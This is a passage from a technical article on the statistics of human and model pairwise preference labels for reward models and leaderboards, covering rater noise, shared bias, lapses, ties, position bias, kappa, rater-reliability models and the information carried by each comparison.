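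The less consistent half rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, enough to flip many labels near the cut-off of 50. Majority labels therefore depend on who does the rating, but this doesn't show which group was right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model. The annotators were also rating prompts for harm, so the 18.6% can't be used as an error rate for pairwise choices between responses.

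Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept the objection that choice models already allow for wavering. They write that someone who picks response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that it can be reasonable to train on it. But they argue that a noise model can't distinguish this person from someone with no preference, or from someone whose choices follow the wording or layout. They add that the inconsistency they measured is associated with lower harm ratings, so it isn't symmetric noise that averages out.

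The first half of that objection matters less for pairwise choices than it might seem, because a rater with no preference behaves exactly like a rater judging two equally good responses, and a gap of zero correctly describes both. The second half is more serious. If a layout or phrasing sways a rater in the same direction on both passes, test-retest agreement counts the effect as a stable preference. The 44% of personal difference in the video study could include some of these effects, although the researchers randomised which video appeared on which side.

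In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifty people choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. On 200 occasions, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected and presented it as their choice. They did not object 91% of the time, and some praised the rejected response in detail.

Wu takes this as evidence that the experiment's context shapes preferences that people then report as their own. It also suggests that written justifications are poor evidence of why someone chose a response. But the participants never saw the two responses side by side again or chose a second time. Someone who has forgotten which of two similar answers they picked might still pick it again, so a 91% failure to notice is compatible with high or low test-retest agreement.

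Having annotators repeat some choices would settle more of this without adding much work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to estimate an average for a large group but not to judge individuals, because with 20 repeats an observed rate of 73% has a 95% interval from about 54% to 92%.

### Errors that everyone makes

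Consistency and agreement can both be high when everyone is wrong. Up to this point the shared part $D$ has counted as quality. Suppose instead that $D = Q + B$, where $Q$ is the gap in quality and $B$ is a bias common to all raters, such as a liking for longer responses. If the bias is unrelated to quality and makes up a share $b$ of the variance of $D$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{(1-b)\,\rho_{\text{inter}}}}{\pi}.$$

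The next table applies this to the invented raters. The last column shows how often the majority of an unlimited number of raters would pick the better response.

| Share of $D$ that is bias | Agreement | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of an unlimited panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 80% | 100% |
| One third | 73% | 73% | 80% |
| One half | 73% | 70% | 75% |
| Two thirds | 73% | 66% | 70% |
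| All | 73% | 50% | 50% |

If a third of what the raters share is bias, each rater is right 73% of the time instead of 80%, and they still agree on 73% of pairs. (The two rates match by coincidence.) The panel's accuracy falls further, from 100% to 80%. Adding raters removes their personal differences and momentary noise, so the panel measures quality plus bias very precisely.

No statistic based on agreement can detect this. The raters' choices depend on $Q$ and $B$ only through their sum, so changing $Q$ and $B$ without changing $D$ leaves the probability of every choice the same. Kappa, unanimity, test-retest agreement and the three-part split are all calculated from those choices, so they stay the same too. If every annotator preferred, say, oversaturated colours, the intervals around the video ratings would still shrink in the same way with more votes.

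Whether a preference for longer responses is a bias depends on what the developer wants to measure. It is part of quality if quality means whatever people choose, but an error if quality means being correct or useful and the extra words add nothing. The preference can also be partly shared and partly personal. Zhang and colleagues note that annotators tend to favour long responses in aggregate, but found that verbosity was the most common source of disagreement between individuals.

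To detect a shared error, a developer needs information from outside the raters' choices. One source is pairs with a known answer, such as maths problems where only one response is correct. Independent errors can't push accuracy below the agreement rate, so accuracy clearly below agreement on the same pairs is strong evidence of a shared error. Accuracy at or above the agreement rate doesn't rule one out. In the second row of the table, a third of the shared variance is bias, but accuracy has only just fallen to the agreement rate.

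A more sensitive test would compare accuracy with the 80% expected if the gaps are normally distributed. It would need about 260 independent judgments to have a good chance of telling 80% from 73%, and it would be only as reliable as the assumption about the gaps. Raters might also be less swayed by length when there is a definite answer to check.

An experiment that changes only the suspected feature is more direct. A developer could pad a response with words that add nothing and ask raters to choose between the padded and original versions. If the raters have no shared liking for length, the padded version should win about half the time. Suppose a third of the invented raters' shared variance is a liking for length, and the padding amounts to one standard deviation of it. The padded version would then win 79% of the time, and 50 raters would be enough to detect the difference.

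The reworded prompts in PluriHarms are a similar case. In two of the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the average harm rating barely changed with the wording. In the third, about the reactor, it fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Random inconsistency in individual ratings would mostly average out over some 90 annotators, so a drop this large means the wording shifted many of their ratings in the same direction. The shift is an error only if the two requests are equally dangerous, which can't be determined from the ratings alone.

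A reward model's behaviour is weaker evidence about its raters. When Wu trained reward models on labels with half of the preferences swapped, leaving no information about what anyone preferred, the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A reward model can therefore favour long responses without having learned that from people.

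## Ties, position bias, lapses and unequal raters

The conversion from agreement to noise assumes that raters read every pair, always pick a response, ignore which response comes first and are all equally noisy. Real raters break every one of these assumptions, which can make them look noisier or steadier than they are, depending on which one they break. An error of a few percentage points in the agreement rate can change the noise ratio severalfold.

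### Lapses

A lapse is a judgment made without regard to the responses, such as a click from someone who has stopped reading. Noise mostly affects close pairs, but a lapse can just as easily spoil an obvious one. If a share $L$ of each rater's judgments are coin flips, the chance of picking the better response falls from $p$ to $(1-L)p + L/2$, so the margin $2p-1$ shrinks by the factor $1-L$. Agreement multiplies two margins together, which gives

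$$2A - 1 = (1-L)^2\,E\left[(2p-1)^2\right].$$

Dividing $2A-1$ by $(1-L)^2$ before converting corrects for lapses. With a lapse rate of 10%, the invented raters' 0.46 becomes 0.568, so they would agree on 78.4% of pairs if they always paid attention.

| Lapse rate | Agreement without lapses | Noise ratio, equal gaps | Noise ratio, normal gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.0% | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 75.5% | 0.88 | 0.39 |
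| 10% | 78.4% | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 85.9% | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 96.9% | 0.22 | 0.005 |

Ignoring lapses therefore overstates the noise, and by a lot if the gaps are normally distributed. At a lapse rate of 32%, lapses alone would explain all of the disagreement. Lapses affect the estimate of accuracy much less. With normally distributed gaps, the estimated share of comparisons in which raters pick the better response, counting lapses, is 81.0% if we assume a 10% lapse rate and 80.2% if we assume no lapses.

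A developer can estimate the lapse rate by adding pairs in which one response is obviously bad. An attentive rater should get nearly all of these right, so the error rate on them is about $L/2$. A precise estimate takes many pairs. With five errors in 100 pairs, the estimated lapse rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 23%. The normal-gap noise ratio would be 0.43 at the low end of that interval and 0.07 at the high end.

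The effect of lapses also depends on whether everyone lapses occasionally or a few people lapse all the time. If 10% of a large pool of raters flip coins on every pair, the amount by which agreement between two random raters exceeds 50% is multiplied by the same factor of 0.81. For test-retest agreement the factor is only 0.90, because a person's two judgments are either both attentive or both random. Average test-retest agreement would then be 75.6% when inter-rater agreement is 73%, and splitting the variance into taste and noise would attribute about 6% of it to stable personal differences that don't exist.

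Even rare lapses can hide the difference between the two link functions. At a gap of three standard deviations, a lapse rate of 0.6% raises Thurstone's predicted error rate from 1.3 to 4.3 per thousand, the same as the logistic prediction without lapses.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, built coin flips into a Bradley-Terry model to study the choices of language models. The chance of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ is

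$$p_{ij} = \frac{\alpha}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}},$$

where the $\theta$s are the items' scores and $\alpha$ is the lapse rate. The coin-flip term comes from an earlier model of luck in games. Chawla and colleagues included it because language models often refuse to choose in hard moral cases, and may state that they are picking at random.

They asked seven open-weight language models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Many of the choices formed patterns that neither noise nor coin flips can produce. In Thurstone's and Bradley and Terry's models, a rater who usually picks X over Y and Y over Z must pick X over Z at least as often as in the more lopsided of those two comparisons. Coin flips pull every probability towards 50% by the same proportion,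 so this rule still holds when a rater sometimes answers at random. But gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues therefore let each model switch between up to five different orderings, each with its own lapse rate. In most cases, this version predicted unseen pairs at least as well as the single-ordering versions. If human raters also switch between standards, say by judging some pairs on accuracy and others on tone, a correction for lapses will remove only part of what looks like noise.

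### Ties

Some interfaces let raters call a pair a tie, and the agreement rate then depends on how the researchers count those answers. Suppose the invented raters judge 1,000 pairs with normally distributed gaps and declare a tie whenever the gap they perceive is small. If each of them calls 20% of the pairs ties, their answers should look roughly like this:

| | Rater 2 picks response 1 | Rater 2 picks response 2 | Rater 2 calls a tie |
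|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 picks response 1** | 269 | 57 | 74 |
| **Rater 1 picks response 2** | 57 | 269 | 74 |
| **Rater 1 calls a tie** | 74 | 74 | 52 |

These are the same raters as before, so they would agree on 73% of the pairs if they had to choose. The three usual ways of scoring ties give very different results:

| Rule | Calculation | Agreement | Noise ratio, normal gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
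| Drop every pair with a tie | 538 / 652 | 82.5% | 0.17 |
| Replace each tie with a coin flip | (538 + 348/2 − 0) / 1,000 | 71.2% | 0.62 |
| Count a tie as a third answer | (538 + 52) / 1,000 | 59.0% | 2.58 |
| *No ties allowed* | | *73.0%* | *0.51* |

Dropping ties makes the raters look steadier than they are, because it removes mostly close pairs, where they would often have disagreed. Replacing ties with coin flips makes them look slightly noisier than they are, because a rater who calls a tie usually leans a little towards the better response, and a forced choice would have kept that information. The 59.0% can't be used in the two-option formula, because the formula assumes that random answers match on 50% of pairs, and random answers with these frequencies would match on only 36%.

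The better correction uses the whole table. The 20% tie rate means these raters call a tie when the perceived gap is within about 0.25 standard deviations of zero. With that threshold, raters make opposite choices on 11.4% of pairs only if the latent correlation is about 0.66, which brings the noise ratio back to 0.51. Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to include ties in 1967.

The choice of rule matters just as much in real data. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators agreed on about 72% of the pairs where both chose a response. Replacing their undecided answers with coin flips lowers agreement to about 65.5%, which doubles the normal-gap noise ratio from 0.57 to 1.14.

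### Position bias

Some raters favour whichever response they see first. The choice models represent this as a constant added to the perceived gap in favour of the first response. This bias raises agreement when both raters see the pair in the same order, because it pushes them towards the same answer, and lowers it when they see the pair in opposite orders.

The table applies this to the invented raters, with normally distributed gaps and the same true noise ratio of 0.51 in every row.

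| Share of first responses picked | Agreement, same order | Inferred noise ratio | Agreement, reversed order | Inferred noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.0% | 0.51 | 73.0% | 0.51 |
| 60% | 73.9% | 0.47 | 68.7% | 0.81 |
| 70% | 76.7% | 0.35 | 56.6% | 3.8 |

Reversing the order distorts the estimate far more than keeping it the same. If the developer randomises the order separately for each rater, a 60% preference for the first response gives 71.3% agreement and an inferred ratio of 0.61. Randomising keeps position bias from favouring either response overall, but the bias still appears as extra noise.

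When both judgments use the same order, the correction from the voice experiment applies. It estimates noise and bias together from the agreement rate and the share of judgments that pick the first response. When the orders are reversed, the bias shows up in the disagreements. Without bias, both judgments would pick the first response in 13.5% of pairs and the second in another 13.5%. With a 60% preference for the first, these shares become 25.7% and 5.7%.

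Position bias didn't explain the inconsistent choices that Chawla and colleagues found. They showed every pair in both orders, and the inconsistencies remained when they analysed each order and prompt wording separately.

### Kappa and unbalanced labels

Reading kappa as $2A-1$ works only when both labels are about equally common. In general, if two raters use a label at rates $q_1$ and $q_2$, they would match on a share $A_e = q_1q_2 + (1-q_1)(1-q_2)$ of items by chance, and Cohen's kappa is

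$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

When one label dominates, kappa can be near zero even though the raters almost always agree.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether chatbots know when to apply a user's stored preferences. Two annotators checked 400 situations to see whether the user's request was natural and answerable, and they agreed on 97.75% of them. One annotator rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with no overlap. At those rejection rates, chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, so kappa was −0.010.

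The same two annotators also judged whether the user's preference applied in each of the 400 situations. They agreed on 99.25% of them, and kappa was 0.985, which equals $2A-1$ to three decimal places. The agreement rates differ by only 1.5 points, but the second set of labels was close to balanced. There were too few bad requests to establish whether the annotators could recognise one, so the low kappa doesn't show that they were careless about answerability.

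When raters compare responses, the balance of the labels depends on how the choices are coded. Labels of "first" and "second" will be roughly balanced if the order is random, even if one model wins nearly every time, but labels of "new model" and "old model" may not be. Suppose the invented raters agree on 73% of pairs and each picks the new model 70% of the time. Chance agreement is then 58% and kappa is 0.36. Treating that kappa as $2A-1$ would raise the equal-gap noise ratio from 1.02 to 1.4, although the raters made the same choices. Converting the raw agreement rate is safer.

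### Three unequal raters

With two raters, a single agreement rate can't show which of them is noisier. A third rater can settle this if the gaps are equal and the errors are independent. Write $m_i = 2p_i - 1$ for rater $i$'s margin, so that each pairwise rate satisfies $2A_{ij} - 1 = m_i m_j$. Multiplying two of these equations and dividing by the third leaves one unknown:

$$m_1^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

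Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 80% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 65%. The products of their margins are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, so $m_1^2 = 0.6 \times 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.8$. Rater 1's margin is 0.894, so its choice probability is about 95%. The same steps give 84% for rater 2 and 72% for rater 3.

| Rater | Choice probability, equal gaps | Noise ratio, equal gaps | Noise ratio, normal gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
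| 1 | 94.7% | 0.38 | No solution |
| 2 | 83.5% | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 72.4% | 2.84 | 2.03 |

Averaging the three agreement rates and converting the average gives an equal-gap ratio of 1.1. This is about right for rater 2, but nearly three times the correct value for rater 1 and less than half the correct value for rater 3.

The last column converts each rate to a latent correlation with the arcsine formula and solves for the raters in the same way. This fails for rater 1, because quality would have to explain more than 100% of the variance in that rater's perceptions. The failure is small, since agreement of 65.8% instead of 65% between raters 2 and 3 would make rater 1 exactly noiseless. But the solution depends heavily on how the gaps are distributed, as the same three rates imply that rater 1 is good but fallible if the gaps are equal, and practically perfect if they are normally distributed.

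Sampling error also makes these estimates uncertain. With 1,000 shared pairs, the 95% interval for rater 1's choice probability is about 91% to 98%. With 100 pairs, the interval extends above 100%. The three *AttuneBench* rates, 61.2%, 49.1% and 62.6%, have no solution because the product of their $2A-1$ values is negative, and it would have to equal a product of squared margins. With the other two rates unchanged, the 49.1% rate would have to be at least 52.8% for a solution to exist.

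Three raters give three equations for three unknowns, so the assumptions can't be checked. Adding a fourth rater makes a check possible, because there are then six equations for four unknowns. If the assumptions hold, $(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{34}-1)$ should equal $(2A_{13}-1)(2A_{24}-1)$. A clear difference would mean that the gaps vary or that some raters share errors.

### Models fitted to every comparison

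Leaderboards include many comparisons of the same items, so researchers can estimate the items' scores and the raters' reliability together. They choose the values that make the observed choices most likely. A rater whose choices fit the estimated ranking gets a higher reliability estimate and more influence on the ranking.

The models define reliability differently. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) presents Crowd-BT, which gives each rater a probability $\eta$ of reporting the true preference instead of its opposite. This probability is 1 for a perfect rater, 0.5 for a spammer who answers at random, and 0 for someone who reverses every answer. Chen and colleagues also give a version with Thurstone's normal curve, but chose the logistic curve because it takes less computation.

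*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) presents BBQ, a model in which each rater makes an informed Bradley-Terry choice with probability $q$ and otherwise picks either option with equal probability. This is the lapse model with $L = 1-q$. It is also closely related to Crowd-BT, which reverses an answer with probability $1-\eta$. BBQ multiplies the margin by $q$ and Crowd-BT multiplies it by $2\eta-1$, so a $q$ of 0.90 and an $\eta$ of 0.95 give the same choice probabilities. Unlike $2\eta-1$, $q$ can't go below zero, so BBQ can ignore a rater who usually picks the worse option but can't learn from their reversed answers.

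*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) models each rater's noise directly. Rater $u$ has a precision $\gamma_u$ and chooses item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $F(\gamma_u(s_i - s_j))$, where $F$ is the normal or logistic curve. In the normal version, the rater's comparison noise is $\sigma_u = \sqrt{2}/\gamma_u$. A rater with negative precision tends to prefer the worse item.

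Low precision and lapses can explain the same choices on close pairs but predict different accuracy on easy ones. Suppose one rater is right 76% of the time on pairs where a better rater is right 84% of the time. The first rater's noise could be 1.4 times as large, or the two raters could be equally precise but the first lapses and chooses at random on 24% of pairs. If the quality gap between the items triples, the noisier rater will be right 98% of the time and the lapsing rater only 88%. Data with a single gap size can't distinguish these explanations.

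#### Fixing the scale

Precision models, like simpler choice models, don't determine the zero point or unit of the scores, so both are set by convention. Jin and colleagues set the zero point by requiring the scores to sum to zero. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, prove that the zero point and the unit are the only ambiguities as long as the items aren't all equally good. They fix the unit by requiring the logarithms of the precisions to sum to zero. A precision of 2 therefore means twice the group's geometric mean and doesn't measure noise in quality points.

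In Crowd-BT, the unit for scores is the noise of an ideal rater, whose $\eta$ is 1. Researchers can set the zero point by making the scores sum to zero, or by adding an imaginary item with a fixed score that wins once and loses once against every real item. The imaginary item also prevents infinite scores when one group of items never loses to another.

BBQ uses prior distributions instead. Its prior for $q$ has the same effect as ten extra judgments by each rater, nine of them informed. In a dataset where raters average 36 comparisons, the prior supplies more than a fifth of the evidence about each rater, so an estimated $q$ partly reflects the researchers' starting assumption.

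#### What the experiments found

Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on human judgments of chatbots and compressed images. They repeatedly resampled the raters and counted how often each method's top-ranked item matched the top item in a reference ranking. The clearest differences between methods came from a study in which 112 people compared 28 image compression models. The researchers had screened 50 of the 112 for colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display quality.

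| Raters | Bradley-Terry, equal raters | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| All | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

BBQ did best in every group, and its advantage was largest without screening. All three methods recovered the whole ranking about equally well, each with a rank correlation of 0.921 when everyone was included. On MT-Bench, a dataset of chatbot comparisons, all three picked the right winner every time. On HUMAINE, a much larger one, BBQ picked it 98.5% of the time, the equal-rater model 97.4%, and Crowd-BT only 82.7%.

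The prior explains a good part of BBQ's lead over the equal-rater model in the image study. When the researchers gave the equal-rater model a much stronger prior on the items' scores, it picked the right winner at least 99.5% of the time in the full image dataset, about as often as BBQ. The stronger prior slightly worsened the overall ranking. On another image dataset, BBQ kept a small lead under most of the same settings. Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation and funded the image study.

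Xu and colleagues simulated judges with different precisions and compared their own model with ordinary Bradley-Terry, which treats all judges as equal. Their model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time. The Bradley-Terry intervals contained them less often, and coverage worsened as the number of comparisons grew. Averaging a precise judge's steep logistic curve with a noisy judge's flatter one doesn't produce another logistic curve, so the Bradley-Terry estimates stay biased as comparisons are added, while the intervals around them shrink.

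*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* gives a proof that estimating each rater's precision makes scores less variable in large samples than assuming all raters are equally precise. The proof requires that raters differ in precision, that the precision model is correct, and that all judgments are independent given the true scores and precisions.

#### Where independence still matters

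That last condition is hard to meet on a leaderboard. The items are usually whole models, while raters judge individual responses. If a strong model writes one bad answer, everyone who sees that answer will probably mark it down. The fit treats these judgments as independent errors, which makes its confidence intervals too narrow.

Differences in taste can also be mistaken for noise. When Chawla and colleagues fitted their model to human choices about the runaway car, choices in the largest component, with 59% of the comparisons, favored children and pregnant women. Choices in a second, with 26%, favored doctors and executives at their expense. Under a precision model, someone who consistently held the second view would look very noisy or even adversarial. Xu and colleagues note that precision measures how sharply a judge follows the learned ranking, not whether the judge is correct.

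Shared errors can reverse the raters' ranking by estimated accuracy. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time, except that on a fifth of the pairs raters 1 and 2 both pick the longer response, which is better half the time. Raters 1 and 2 then agree with each other on 74.4% of pairs, and each agrees with rater 3 on 64.4%. The three-rater formula estimates accuracies of 85% for raters 1 and 2 and 71% for rater 3, when their real accuracies are 74% and 80%.

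## How much information one comparison carries

A pairwise comparison has two possible outcomes, so it can carry at most one bit of information. How much noise reduces that amount depends on whether the developer wants to learn what another rater would choose, which response is better, or how large the quality gap is.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability $p$, it is

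$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone sees how a fair coin landed and reports the result, but gets it wrong 20% of the time. After the report, the side reported has a probability of 80%. Uncertainty has fallen from 1 bit to $H(0.8) = 0.72$ bits, so the report carries 0.28 bits. The figure is low because even a random guess, which carries no information, is right half the time.

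The same calculation works for the invented raters, who agree on 73% of pairs. The responses are in random order, so each has a 50% chance of winning before anyone judges the pair. The table shows the results for normally distributed gaps and the range of results possible across all distributions of gaps.

| What the label is informative about | Calculation | Bits, normal gaps | Bits, any gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
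| Another rater's label | $1 - H(0.730)$ | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Which response is better | $1 - H(0.802)$ | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.36 |
| The gap, including its size | $1 - E[H(p)]$ | 0.40 | 0.36 to 0.46 |

One rater's label carries less information about another rater's label than about which response is better, because the other label has noise of its own. It carries the most information about the gap in quality between the responses, because it is also evidence of the gap's size. If a rater picks response 1, a large gap in its favor becomes more likely than a small one. With normally distributed gaps, one label reduces the variance of the developer's estimate of the gap by 42%.

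The 0.16 bits matter to someone predicting what other raters will choose, and the 0.28 bits to someone choosing between the two responses. The 0.40 bits matter most for reward models and leaderboards, which must learn how far apart the responses are. The 0.40 figure is also fairly safe to use without knowing how the gaps vary, because it depends mostly on the average squared margin, which the agreement rate determines.

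### Locating the gap

Bits measure how much a label reduces uncertainty on average. Fisher information measures how precisely many labels would locate one particular gap. For a choice between two options, it is

$$I(d) = \frac{(dp/dd)^2}{p(1-p)},$$

the squared slope of the choice curve divided by the variance of a single label. With $n$ independent labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,I(d)}$.

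Under Thurstone's model, a label's Fisher information is highest when the gap is zero, where it equals $2/(\pi\sigma^2)$. If a rater could report the perceived gap as a number, with the same noise, each reading would have a Fisher information of $1/\sigma^2$. A label therefore provides at most 64% as much information as a reading, and matching 100 readings takes at least 157 labels. Under Bradley-Terry, a label's Fisher information is $p(1-p)/\beta^2$, which peaks at $1/(4\beta^2)$. A numerical reading with logistic noise has a Fisher information of $1/(3\beta^2)$, so a label provides at most 75% as much.

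| Gap, in units of $\sigma$ | Correct choices, normal link | Bits about which response is better | Fisher information relative to a reading, normal | Fisher information relative to a reading, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 64% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.11 | 58% | 61% |
| 1 | 84% | 0.37 | 44% | 36% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.84 | 13% | 8% |
| 3 | 99.87% | 0.99 | 1.5% | 1.3% |

Close pairs are the least informative by one measure and the most informative by the other, because the two measures answer different questions. One label on a close pair is nearly a coin flip, so it barely helps to identify the better response. But the share of votes that each response wins changes fastest when the gap is small. With 100 votes, raising the gap from zero to $0.3\sigma$ raises the expected number of wins from 50 to 62, an increase of more than two standard errors. Raising it from $3\sigma$ to $3.3\sigma$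 changes the expected number from 99.87 to 99.95, which is too small a difference to detect with that many votes.

*The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) points out that the best pairs are hard to choose in advance because the choice depends on the unknown qualities that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Comparing a response with itself is useless, even though the quality gap is zero, because that gap is already known.

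Large gaps are sometimes easier to measure through an intermediate response. Suppose A is $3\sigma$ better than C and the budget is 1,000 comparisons. Comparing A and C directly gives a standard error of $0.26\sigma$. If B is halfway between them, 500 comparisons of A with B and 500 of B with C reduce the standard error to $0.12\sigma$. But errors accumulate over long chains. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested several ways of choosing pairs with crowdworkers. Comparing items only with their neighbors in a chain generally gave the largest errors, and spreading comparisons across all pairs gave the smallest. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) uses Fisher information to bound the error in estimated scores because Fisher information reflects both which items people compared and how far apart those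 items are.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) used "high information" for pairs whose texts were dissimilar. Training on these pairs often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more. This result doesn't test whether small quality gaps are more informative, because two very different texts can be equally good.

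Shen and colleagues also reversed 30% of the labels in four preference datasets. Reversing that many labels at random multiplies each margin by 0.4, which reduces Fisher information on the closest pairs to 16% of the original. A developer would need about six times as many comparisons to measure those gaps equally well. The reward models still reached 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, which Shen and colleagues describe as robust. However, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and a model with a peak of 70% would score about 55% at the low end of that range. The reversals also pushed the models' predicted probabilities towards 50%, as expected if they learned smaller gaps.

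### Would numbers be better?

The 64% figure assumes that people are equally noisy when they give a number and when they choose between two items. Shah and colleagues tested this on seven tasks, such as estimating the areas of circles and the pitch of piano notes. They assigned 100 workers per task to give either numbers or comparisons, then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two was larger.

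Direct comparisons contained fewer errors in all five tasks that had correct answers. The error rate was 6% versus 17% for circles and 20% versus 29% for piano notes. For the two tasks without correct answers, the researchers measured disagreement instead. Comparisons produced less disagreement about the relevance of search results (31% versus 35%) but slightly more about advertising taglines (44% versus 42%). Workers finished the comparison version of each task in 44% to 73% of the time the other version took.

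On the closest pairs, a comparison label and a numerical reading have equal Fisher information if the reading's noise variance is $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times the comparison's. The error rates for piano notes imply a ratio of about 2.3 if all gaps are equal, so comparisons should be more informative. For counting spelling mistakes, where the error rates were 40% and 42%, the ratio is about 1.6, so the two methods should be roughly equally informative.

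Shah and colleagues estimated the underlying values from groups of five workers, and the results for spelling and piano notes fit these predictions. The average squared error for spelling was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with numbers. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with numbers. For distances between cities, the ratio is only about 1.3, which should favor numbers, but comparisons had half the error, possibly because workers differed in how they used the numerical scale, which matters less when they only have to choose. The experiments didn't test judgments of chatbot responses, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a score out of ten contains more information than a choice.

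### Using labels to choose

Suppose a developer has two responses to each prompt and keeps the one a rater picks. If the gaps are normally distributed, the quality gain over random choice is $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the gain from perfect choices, where $\rho$ is the latent correlation between two raters. The invented raters would give 81% of the gain from perfect choices.

The raters choose correctly on 80% of pairs, so if their errors were equally common at every gap size, they would capture only 60% of the possible gain. They capture more because most of their errors are on close pairs, where choosing the worse response loses little of the gain. If all gaps were equal, they would capture 68%. Shared bias also reduces the gain they capture. With normally distributed gaps, they capture 66% if bias makes up a third of the variance they share.

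The next table shows how much extra votes help if the raters' errors are independent.

| Votes per pair | Majority correct, equal gaps | Majority correct, normal gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.9% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 85.8% |
| 5 | 96.8% | 88.4% |

The improvement is much smaller with normally distributed gaps, because extra votes barely improve accuracy on very close pairs. Errors on those pairs also do the least harm, so a developer who wants good responses on average may do better to use the extra votes on new pairs.

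When errors aren't independent, extra votes converge on whatever the raters share, including any bias.

Even without a shared bias, a majority vote ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A by $2\beta$, and the other 40% prefer response B by $6\beta$. Under Bradley-Terry, A wins 53% of the votes, although B is better by $1.2\beta$ on average. The same problem affects reward models trained on pooled choices, and adding more binary labels doesn't fix it. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to people with different tastes converges on a Borda ranking instead of on average preference. A Borda ranking scores each response by how often it beats the others.

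### Finer answers

If raters can report the strength of a preference as reliably as its direction, finer answer scales recover much of the lost information. The next table applies this to the invented raters with normally distributed gaps, showing how much of the variance in quality gaps a single answer explains.

| Answer format | Variance in gaps explained | Relative to a numerical reading |
|---|---|---|
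| Two options | 42% | 64% |
| Two options and a tie, with 20% ties | 49% | 75% |
| Four options (much or slightly better), used equally often | 57% | 86% |
| Numerical reading | 66% | 100% |

Offering four options instead of two provides more than half of the extra information that a numerical answer would give, so very fine scales add little more.

Film ratings show a similar pattern. *How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) estimated how much information ratings contain about people's preferences, using data from an earlier study in which people rated the same films twice. If each rating depends only on the same stable preference and on independent noise, the information the two ratings share is a lower limit on what one rating contains about the preference. This limit was 0.42 bits for a two-point scale, 0.83 for a six-point scale and 0.81 for a ten-point scale.

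The lower limit can be well below the true value. For example, the invented raters' labels carry 0.16 bits about each other but 0.40 bits about the gap. If people gave the two ratings on the two-point scale equally often, 0.42 bits would correspond to repeating 86% of ratings, and each rating would carry 0.62 to 0.73 bits about the underlying preference. The 68.0% repeat rate for chatbot responses in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a lower limit of 0.10 bits. The film figure may be higher because people know whether they liked a film. They may also remember their first rating, which would inflate the estimate and could push it above the true value.

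Finer scales take longer to use, so Kluver and colleagues also estimated the information per second, at 0.108 bits for the two-point scale and 0.188 bits for the ten-point scale. By these figures, a ten-point rating takes about 11% longer but carries 92% more information. The timings came from a different study, and the researchers hadn't yet compared the scales directly in an experiment. They also found that coarse ratings made recommender systems' predictions less informative for users.

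*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team recorded four strengths of preference but merged the two strongest and discarded the other two. Liu and colleagues propose turning each answer into a number instead. "Slightly better" would become 0.75, and the instructions would define it to mean that 75% of people prefer that response. They prove that finer labels reduce the risk of overfitting if the average label on each pair equals the share of people who prefer the first response.

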